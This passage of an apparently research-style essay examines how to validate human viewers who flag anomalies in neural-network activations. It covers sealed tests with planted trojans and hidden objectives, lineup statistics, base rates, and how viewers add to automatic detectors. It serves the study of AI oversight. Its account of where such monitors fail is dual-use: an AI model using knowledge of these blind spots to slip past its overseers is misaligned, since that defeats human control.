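Viewers would most resemble the nurses in how easily their concern could be recorded. Software could keep the kind of log that the case reports lacked. It could also borrow CONCERN's idea and record how long a viewer lingers on a picture or how often they replay a clip. Nobody has tested whether such behaviour reveals anything about a network, and a viewer might linger on a display because it looks attractive. But these records would at least capture hesitations that viewers don't think worth reporting.

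Viewers could also get feedback as quickly as nurses do, or faster, if faults were planted for them to find. Working regularly with one network would let them learn its normal activity, as a GP learns a patient's usual colour, at least until a new version replaces the network.

Once viewers move on to real faults, they are in a position more like the officers'. Hidden faults may be very rare, so even a good viewer could raise mostly false alarms. TSA officials said that they rarely, if ever, learned the outcome of investigations by other agencies, and viewers might just as rarely learn whether an odd display meant anything. If investigators counted every harmless quirk in a flagged network as a success, the viewer's record would be as hard to interpret as SPOT's arrests.

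A laboratory could study unflagged cases much better than an airport can. TSA looked into using checkpoint video to see how people who later faced terrorism charges had behaved. According to GAO, most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras, and the image quality was too poor for studying behaviour. A laboratory that keeps a network's weights and inputs can recreate practically the same activations at any time. If a fault were discovered a year later, researchers could mix the old displays with normal ones and show them to new viewers who didn't know which were which.

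## How an unexplained human flag could be validated

When a viewer can't explain a flag, other people can judge it only by the viewer's track record on cases with known answers and by what they find when they investigate the flagged activations. A laboratory could collect both kinds of evidence.

### A sealed test

One experiment could test whether trained viewers detect anomalies, whether they do so without being able to state the cue, whether they are ahead of the software, and whether they can handle new kinds of anomaly. It might go like this:

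1. Researchers plant several kinds of fault in copies of one network, such as trojans, shortcuts and hidden objectives. For each faulty copy they also train a matched clean one.
2. They reserve some kinds of fault for the final test.
3. Viewers study displays from clean copies until these become familiar. They then practise on a mixture of clean and faulty copies, and learn the right answer after each display.
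4. The researchers choose the best automatic detector, using only the practice models, and stop changing it.
5. Someone who has no contact with the viewers prepares a new set of models, including the reserved faults, and keeps the answers sealed.
6. The viewers rate how strange each display looks. Software stores every rating with the time, a copy of the display and the detector's score.
7. The answers come out only after the last rating.

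A faulty copy has gone through extra training, so viewers who compare it with the untouched original might learn to spot extra training instead of the fault. Each clean copy should therefore get the same amount of extra training on something harmless, such as a preference for British spelling.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used similar controls to test whether language models can report changes to their own activations. In sham runs, nothing was changed. Other runs contained a random change, ideally one that disrupted the network about as much as the real one, so that a model couldn't succeed by noticing general damage. A separate observer saw only the model's visible output. An experiment with people could copy the observer control by showing a second group only the sentences and the network's answers. If that group does as well as the people who see the internals,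 then seeing the internals added nothing.

The results also suggest asking viewers for a rating instead of a yes or no. Across eight models, answers about whether anything had changed were no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5007). But one model that gave the same answer every time was less confident after a real change than after a sham, and its confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. A person too hesitant to raise a flag may also give ratings that differ between real changes and shams.

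Quirky models could supply some of the material, especially questions for which Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, because the output then doesn't show which rule the model used. The best detector that Johnston and colleagues tried on Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.93 on such questions, so viewers would be compared with a strong detector. In the same data, however, all the easy normal examples about city populations had the answer "true" and none of the hard ones did. Viewers who had learned what is normal from the easy examples might therefore find every hard question strange, whether or not the model was using Bob's rule.

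Precision depends more on the number of models than on the number of displays, because displays from one model tend to share its peculiarities. If a viewer who is only guessing gives one overall rating to each of 20 faulty and 20 clean models, the AUROC has a standard error of 0.09, so even a score of 0.65 is only weak evidence of skill. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to 0.04. The test should also include several kinds of fault that were left out of the practice sessions, since any one of them might happen to resemble a fault that was included.

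### Asking for reasons last

A viewer who expects to justify every flag may stop reporting vague impressions, so the software should lock in the rating before asking anything else. It can then ask where the oddity seems to be, and after that what it looked like. An open question should come before a list of possible cues, because the list may suggest a cue the viewer hadn't used.

It is harder to decide when to ask viewers for their reasons. Newell and Shanks want researchers to ask immediately, before people forget or invent a reason, whereas Polanyi's account implies that attention to the details may spoil the skill. An experimenter could ask some viewers for reasons after a random half of the displays and never ask the others. If the viewers who are never asked detect more anomalies, the questions interfere with detection.

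The reasons viewers give for their flags also need testing. A programmer can turn a stated cue into a rule and apply it to the same displays, or explain it to newcomers, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chick sexers' cue. If the viewer and the rule both reach a d′ of 1.5, the viewer has probably stated the whole cue. If the rule reaches only 0.5, most of the viewer's skill is still tacit.

### The lineup protocol

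A good record in a sealed test doesn't show that any particular flag is right. Statisticians have a procedure for checking whether a pattern in a single picture is more than chance, and it doesn't require anybody to name the pattern. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, called it the lineup, after the police procedure in which a witness picks a suspect from a row of people:

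1. A computer makes 19 null displays from data that contain no anomaly.
2. It places the real display among them at random.
3. A viewer who has never seen the real display picks the one that looks most different.

If the real display is just another normal one, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. Buja and colleagues allow a viewer to answer that one picture feels different but "I cannot put my finger on why".

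An ordinary statistical test checks for a feature chosen in advance. Someone who notices two clusters and then tests the same data for two clusters will get a misleadingly strong result, because the data suggested the test. The lineup avoids this by also showing the viewer 19 meaningless decoys, any of which could stand out for any reason.

Several viewers provide stronger evidence. Suppose five people each examine a lineup, and three or more pick the real display. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so by luck, the probability is:

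10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

But the picks are not independent if all five people see the same lineup. One display, null or real, may contain an eye-catching clump by chance, and most viewers may pick it for that reason. If it is the real display, their agreement reflects a single coincidence.

VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, handle this with a Dirichlet distribution, which lets some null displays attract more attention than others. In the simplest version, a parameter α describes how evenly the picks spread. When nothing is wrong, the probability that k of five viewers pick the real display is:

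P(k) = C(5, k) × B(k + α, 5 − k + 19α) / B(α, 19α)

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k viewers out of five, and B is the beta function. If α = 0.1, for example, two viewers of the same lineup would agree on a display 37% of the time by chance, compared with 5% if their picks were independent. The probability that three or more of the five pick the real display by chance would be 0.031, compared with 0.0012 for independent picks.

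The difference can decide whether a result is convincing. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) gives an example in which 12 of 72 observers picked the real plot. Guessing would produce between three and four correct picks. If the observers' picks were independent, a result like this would happen by luck in about one in 4,400 lineups. If α were 0.1 for these plots too, it would happen in about one in ten lineups.

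*vinference*, a software package for such calculations, distinguishes between showing everyone the same lineup, changing only the null displays for each viewer, and changing the real data as well. Changing only the null displays doesn't solve the problem, because a real display that stands out by chance would still attract every viewer. If the suspected anomaly affects a whole network or a broad class of inputs, researchers can make each viewer's real display by running the network on new inputs.

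Fresh inputs also avoid a problem with using the lineup to test flags, which is that a flagged display was chosen for looking strange. Suppose a viewer looks at 1,000 displays from a normal network and flags the strangest. In a lineup with 19 other normal displays, it will still be the strangest with a probability of 1,000/1,019, or 98%. If there are no similar inputs to use instead, each null display should be chosen the same way, as the strangest of 1,000 from a clean network.

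The viewer who raised the flag can't take part in the lineup because they have already seen the real display. They can still do what Buja and colleagues call the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. An administrator shows them a series of null displays and counts how often they report something, which gives their own false-alarm rate. To keep the viewer from assuming that every display is null, the administrator inserts the real one with a known probability.

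### Comparisons with conventional tests

Most research on lineups concerns regression, in which a statistician fits a line to data. The residuals are the differences between the data and the line's predictions, and if the line suits the data, a plot of them looks like a shapeless cloud. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people and conventional tests detect two defects: a curve that the line had missed and a spread that varied across the plot. The study used 7,974 judgements on 1,152 lineups from 443 people recruited online.

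People found fewer defects than the standard tests did. Where the line had missed a curve, the test for that defect rejected the fit in 69% of lineups and people did so in 32%. For uneven spread, the test rejected the fit in 76% and people in 56%. Only one lineup had a defect that people found and the appropriate test missed, and the test missed it narrowly, with a p-value of 0.056.

Li and colleagues see people's lower sensitivity as an advantage, because many of the defects that only the tests found were too small to matter. This argument doesn't transfer well to neural networks, where a trojan may leave a faint trace and still do serious harm. Their other argument, which does transfer, is that each test worked well mainly for the defect it was designed to find, while people dealt with both defects without knowing which to expect. Even a suitable test can depend on a setting that somebody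 has to choose. For example, the test for curves lost much of its power on the most complicated shape because its recommended setting was too low.

People have done better in some other comparisons. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, found that lineups performed about as well as conventional tests and outperformed them when contaminated data violated the tests' assumptions. They also report that a few "super-visual" individuals may do better than the conventional test even on the hardest tasks. Some people will always score highest by luck, so these individuals would have to repeat their performance on new lineups to show that skill explains it. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) found lineups more powerful than traditional tests for checking whether data follow a bell curve.

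*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) warns that reading a lineup is not simply like running an unbiased statistical test, because the result varies with people's visual acuity and the design of the display. A viewer may therefore fail to pick the real display only because it is poorly designed.

Colour can also spoil a lineup in the opposite way, by giving away the real data. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that if the real data have a different colour from the null data, viewers can tell them apart by colour alone, so the lineup no longer tests whether the data themselves are distinguishable. The double spike that EleutherAI noticed in its coloured plot would be a good candidate for a lineup in a single colour.

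### Where null displays come from

A correct pick shows only that the real display differs from the null displays, so its meaning depends on how researchers made them.

| Source of the null displays | What a correct pick suggests |
|---|---|
| The same activations, each shuffled separately across inputs | Some activations vary together |
| A network with random weights | The pattern depends on training |
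| The same network on other trusted inputs | These inputs are unusual for this network |
| Matched clean networks on the same inputs | This network is unusual |
| The same search for a view, with shuffled group labels | The search alone doesn't explain the separation |

Shuffling is easy, but it is too weak a test for an anomaly. Some activations vary together in any working network, so viewers might pick the real display every time even if nothing is wrong. Only the comparisons with trusted inputs or clean networks test for an anomaly.

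Shuffled labels are used to test displays that a program has searched for. In an example from Buja and colleagues, a program searched 3,571 gene measurements from each of 72 leukaemia patients for a view that separates the types of leukaemia. The researchers then shuffled the patients' diagnoses 19 times, repeated the search each time and put the real view among the results. Li and colleagues mention a published study in which researchers had overinterpreted this kind of separation between groups.

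Networks with random weights show which patterns appear without any learning, and some of these patterns look surprisingly meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of these models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. They then scored how well another language model's descriptions of the autoencoders' latents predicted which tokens would activate them.

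In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The method can produce bad scores, though. When the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell almost to chance.

The likely reason is that text itself is highly structured, and even a random network preserves some of that structure. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation but don't claim to have shown it. They did find that latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety.

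A striking theme in a display may therefore come from the structure of the text. Viewers' training should include displays from random networks, so that they learn which patterns mean nothing. But a random network is a poor substitute for a clean one in the lineup, because a normal trained network would also look different from it.

Nineteen null displays also show only a small part of normal variation. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) lists this among the protocol's problems, since viewers can compare the real display with only a finite number of others. If a harmless pattern occurs in one normal display in 200, 91% of lineups won't contain another example of it. Running more lineups with new null displays would gradually reveal that the pattern also occurs in normal displays.

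### The cost of rarity

In daily use, anomalies are likely to be rare, and this matters more than the viewer's skill. Suppose one case in 1,000 is anomalous, and a viewer flags 80% of the anomalous cases and 5% of the normal ones. Among 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Of the 5,075 flags, 80 (about 1.6%) are correct, so investigators would have to examine about 63 flags for each real anomaly. Yet this viewer's d′ is about 2.5, higher than the 1.9 of radiologists who could look freely at mammograms.

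A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are correct but misses more anomalies. If strangeness follows the usual bell curves, half of the same viewer's flags would be correct at a threshold that flags about one normal case in 9,000. At that threshold, the viewer would catch only about one anomaly in nine.

Adding more viewers works better. A flag from this viewer multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If a second, equally skilled viewer independently flags the same case, the odds rise another 16-fold, and the probability goes from 1.6% to 20%. A third such flag raises it to 80%, but all three viewers would flag only about half of the anomalies.

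These gains shrink if the viewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the second viewer flags half of the normal cases that misled the first. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, and the probability rises from 1.6% to 2.5%. A sealed test should therefore measure how often viewers raise the same false alarms. If possible, the second viewer should also see a different kind of display, since an artifact in the first might mislead everyone who looks at it.

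Rarity matters less when viewers screen whole models instead of single inputs. If one model in 20 had a hidden fault, 46% of the same viewer's flags would be correct.

### Added value beyond the best detector

A viewer can be accurate and still useless, if the software already finds the same anomalies. The stored detector scores make it possible to test this. Researchers can fit one formula that predicts anomalies from the detector's score alone and another that also uses the viewer's rating:

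log odds of an anomaly = a + b × detector score + c × viewer's rating

The researchers should fit both formulas to one part of the sealed models and compare them on the rest. They should report how many more anomalies the second formula catches at the same false-alarm rate, not just whether c differs significantly from zero. The research on unconscious lie detection showed that a significant difference can be too small to help with individual cases.

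The benefit depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose the detector has a d′ of 1.5, the viewer has a d′ of 1.0, and r is the correlation between their scores within normal cases and within anomalous ones. With bell-shaped scores, the best combination has:

d′² = (1.5² + 1.0² − 2r × 1.5 × 1.0) / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Combined d′ | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 56% |
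| 0.3 | 1.61 | 48% |
| 0.67 | 1.50 | 44% |

The detector alone also catches 44%, so a viewer whose correlation with it is 0.67 adds nothing, despite a respectable d′. If their errors were independent, the same viewer would raise the share to 56%, despite being less accurate than the detector. Researchers should therefore choose and train viewers for how much they add to the detector, not only for their accuracy.

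The comparison also has to give the viewers and the detectors the same information. Even a fair result holds only for the detectors tested. If a better detector appears later, the researchers can run it on the stored activations to see whether the viewers still add anything.

### Following up a single flag

Suppose a listener flags one clip, made from a sentence about train timetables, and can only say that it sounds wrong. The time stamp and the stored clip prevent anyone from embellishing the report later. The investigators can then start with the checks that take the least effort and move on to more demanding ones.

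The researchers first remake the flagged clip from the same sentence. If it now sounds normal, the cause was probably a fault in the software that produces the sounds. They also check for trivial explanations, such as an unusually long sentence. Next they write similar sentences about timetables, turn them into clips and use these in lineups with new listeners. The null clips should come from running sentences of the same length and subject through a matched clean network.

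The number of listeners matters, especially if the flag seems to be wrong. Suppose each listener would pick a truly anomalous clip 40% of the time. With five listeners, at least three would pick it only 32% of the time, so a result below three is weak evidence against the flag. With 20 listeners and independent lineups, at least four would pick it 98% of the time, compared with 1.6% if they were all guessing. If fewer than four pick it, the flag is probably wrong.

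If the anomaly survives, the investigators can try to locate it in the network even if the listener has no idea where it is. They replace the activations from half of the layers with typical values from trusted sentences, make new clips and ask whether these still sound wrong. By repeatedly halving the set of suspect layers, they can narrow 36 layers down to one in six rounds. This works only if a single layer is responsible, and each round needs more lineups.

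Researchers can then change the suspicious activations to typical values while the network processes the sentence and check whether its answer changes. They also need to make random changes of the same size elsewhere, because almost any large disturbance can alter an answer. If changing the suspicious activations has a much larger effect than the random changes, the listener has found something that affects the network's behaviour.

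A lack of effect is less informative. Ferrara describes the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate after someone disables one component. The activations may also matter only for inputs the investigators haven't tried. For example, a trojan might leave a trace in the activations when a sentence contains part of its trigger, without changing the model's answer.

With planted faults, the sealed answers decide whether a flag was correct. For other flags, investigators could use three verdicts and should write down the criteria in advance:

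- **Confirmed:** new viewers or a new measurement can separate the case from fresh null displays, and changing the responsible activations affects the network's behaviour more than comparable changes do.
- **Refuted:** a replication large enough to succeed has failed, the cause lies in the display, or the pattern is just as common in clean networks.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence meets neither standard. This includes patterns that new viewers can reliably recognise but that have no known effect.

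Investigators can confirm that a flagged anomaly is real without explaining it or showing that it is dangerous. They may know which activations are unusual and what happens when they change them, but not why training produced them.

Investigators should also apply the same checks to a random sample of unflagged displays, without knowing which are which.

### Flags that nobody explains

Some flags will go unexplained for years, as massive activations did. A viewer's vague impression may take longer or lead nowhere.

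Unresolved flags should appear separately in the viewer's record. Suppose investigators confirm 10 of 100 flags, refute 60 and can't settle the other 30. The share of correct flags then lies between 10% and 40%. Supporters of the viewer who count the unresolved flags as successes will report a share four times as high as critics who count them as failures.

Developers can act on a flag before anyone has explained it. In the CONCERN trial, hospital staff responded usefully to a warning that didn't give a diagnosis. The response should depend on the viewer's record and on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An unresolved flag from a viewer whose flags are right 2% of the time might justify keeping the activations and testing similar inputs. Two independent flags on a model about to gain access to important systems might justify delaying that access.

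A stored flag can also become useful later, if a new detector or a newly discovered fault draws attention to the same activations. The time stamp will then show that a person noticed them earlier. The researchers should check how many old flags would match randomly chosen displays, because a large enough archive will contain a flag near almost anything.

### Training an algorithm on the flags

Once viewers have rated enough displays, a program might learn to rate them instead. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that replaces people in reading residual plots. From an image of the plot, it estimates how far the residuals are from those of a correct model. On lineups that people had already judged, the network was more sensitive than the people but less sensitive than conventional tests. It agreed with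 these tests on 86% of plots with uneven spread and 80% of plots with a missed curve.

But the researchers trained this program on 80,000 simulated plots instead of human verdicts. They had considered using the verdicts and rejected them because there were too few and they came from experiments with different designs. They could calculate the right answer for each simulated plot because they knew which defects they were looking for. For an anomaly that only a viewer has noticed, the viewer's ratings may be the only training data.

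Those ratings might be too few for the program to learn from the activations. A viewer could rate 3,600 displays in ten hours, but even a simple formula with one weight per activation has 4,096 weights for a single layer of Qwen3-8B. The program could learn more easily from the display itself, which contains fewer numbers. It should use all the ratings, not just the flags, because knowing that a display seemed slightly odd is also useful. Averaging several viewers' ratings of the same displays would remove some of their inconsistency.

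Researchers should judge the program against the sealed answers, not the viewers' opinions, because a program that imitated the viewers perfectly would also repeat all their false alarms. A successful program may do better than the viewers who trained it, just as the formulas fitted to the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians did better than the clinicians.

Success would also make the cue easier to find. Researchers could change one feature of a display at a time and measure how the program's score changes, repeating this thousands of times, more than any viewer would tolerate. If the score depends mainly on one rhythm or one cluster, they can turn the viewers' unexplained skill into an explicit check. Failure would be harder to interpret, because there may be too few ratings, the viewers may be inconsistent, or they may be using something that isn't in the display.

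People would still be needed after a program learned to imitate their ratings. The program has learned to detect only the kinds of oddity noticed by the people whose ratings trained it, and a new version of the network may require new ratings. Viewers could concentrate on a random sample of the displays that the program classifies as normal, where any anomaly would be one it had missed. But anomalies would be even rarer in these displays than before, and the novices who learned to judge mammograms lost much of their improvement within a week. Viewers would therefore need regular practice with planted faults to keep the skill.
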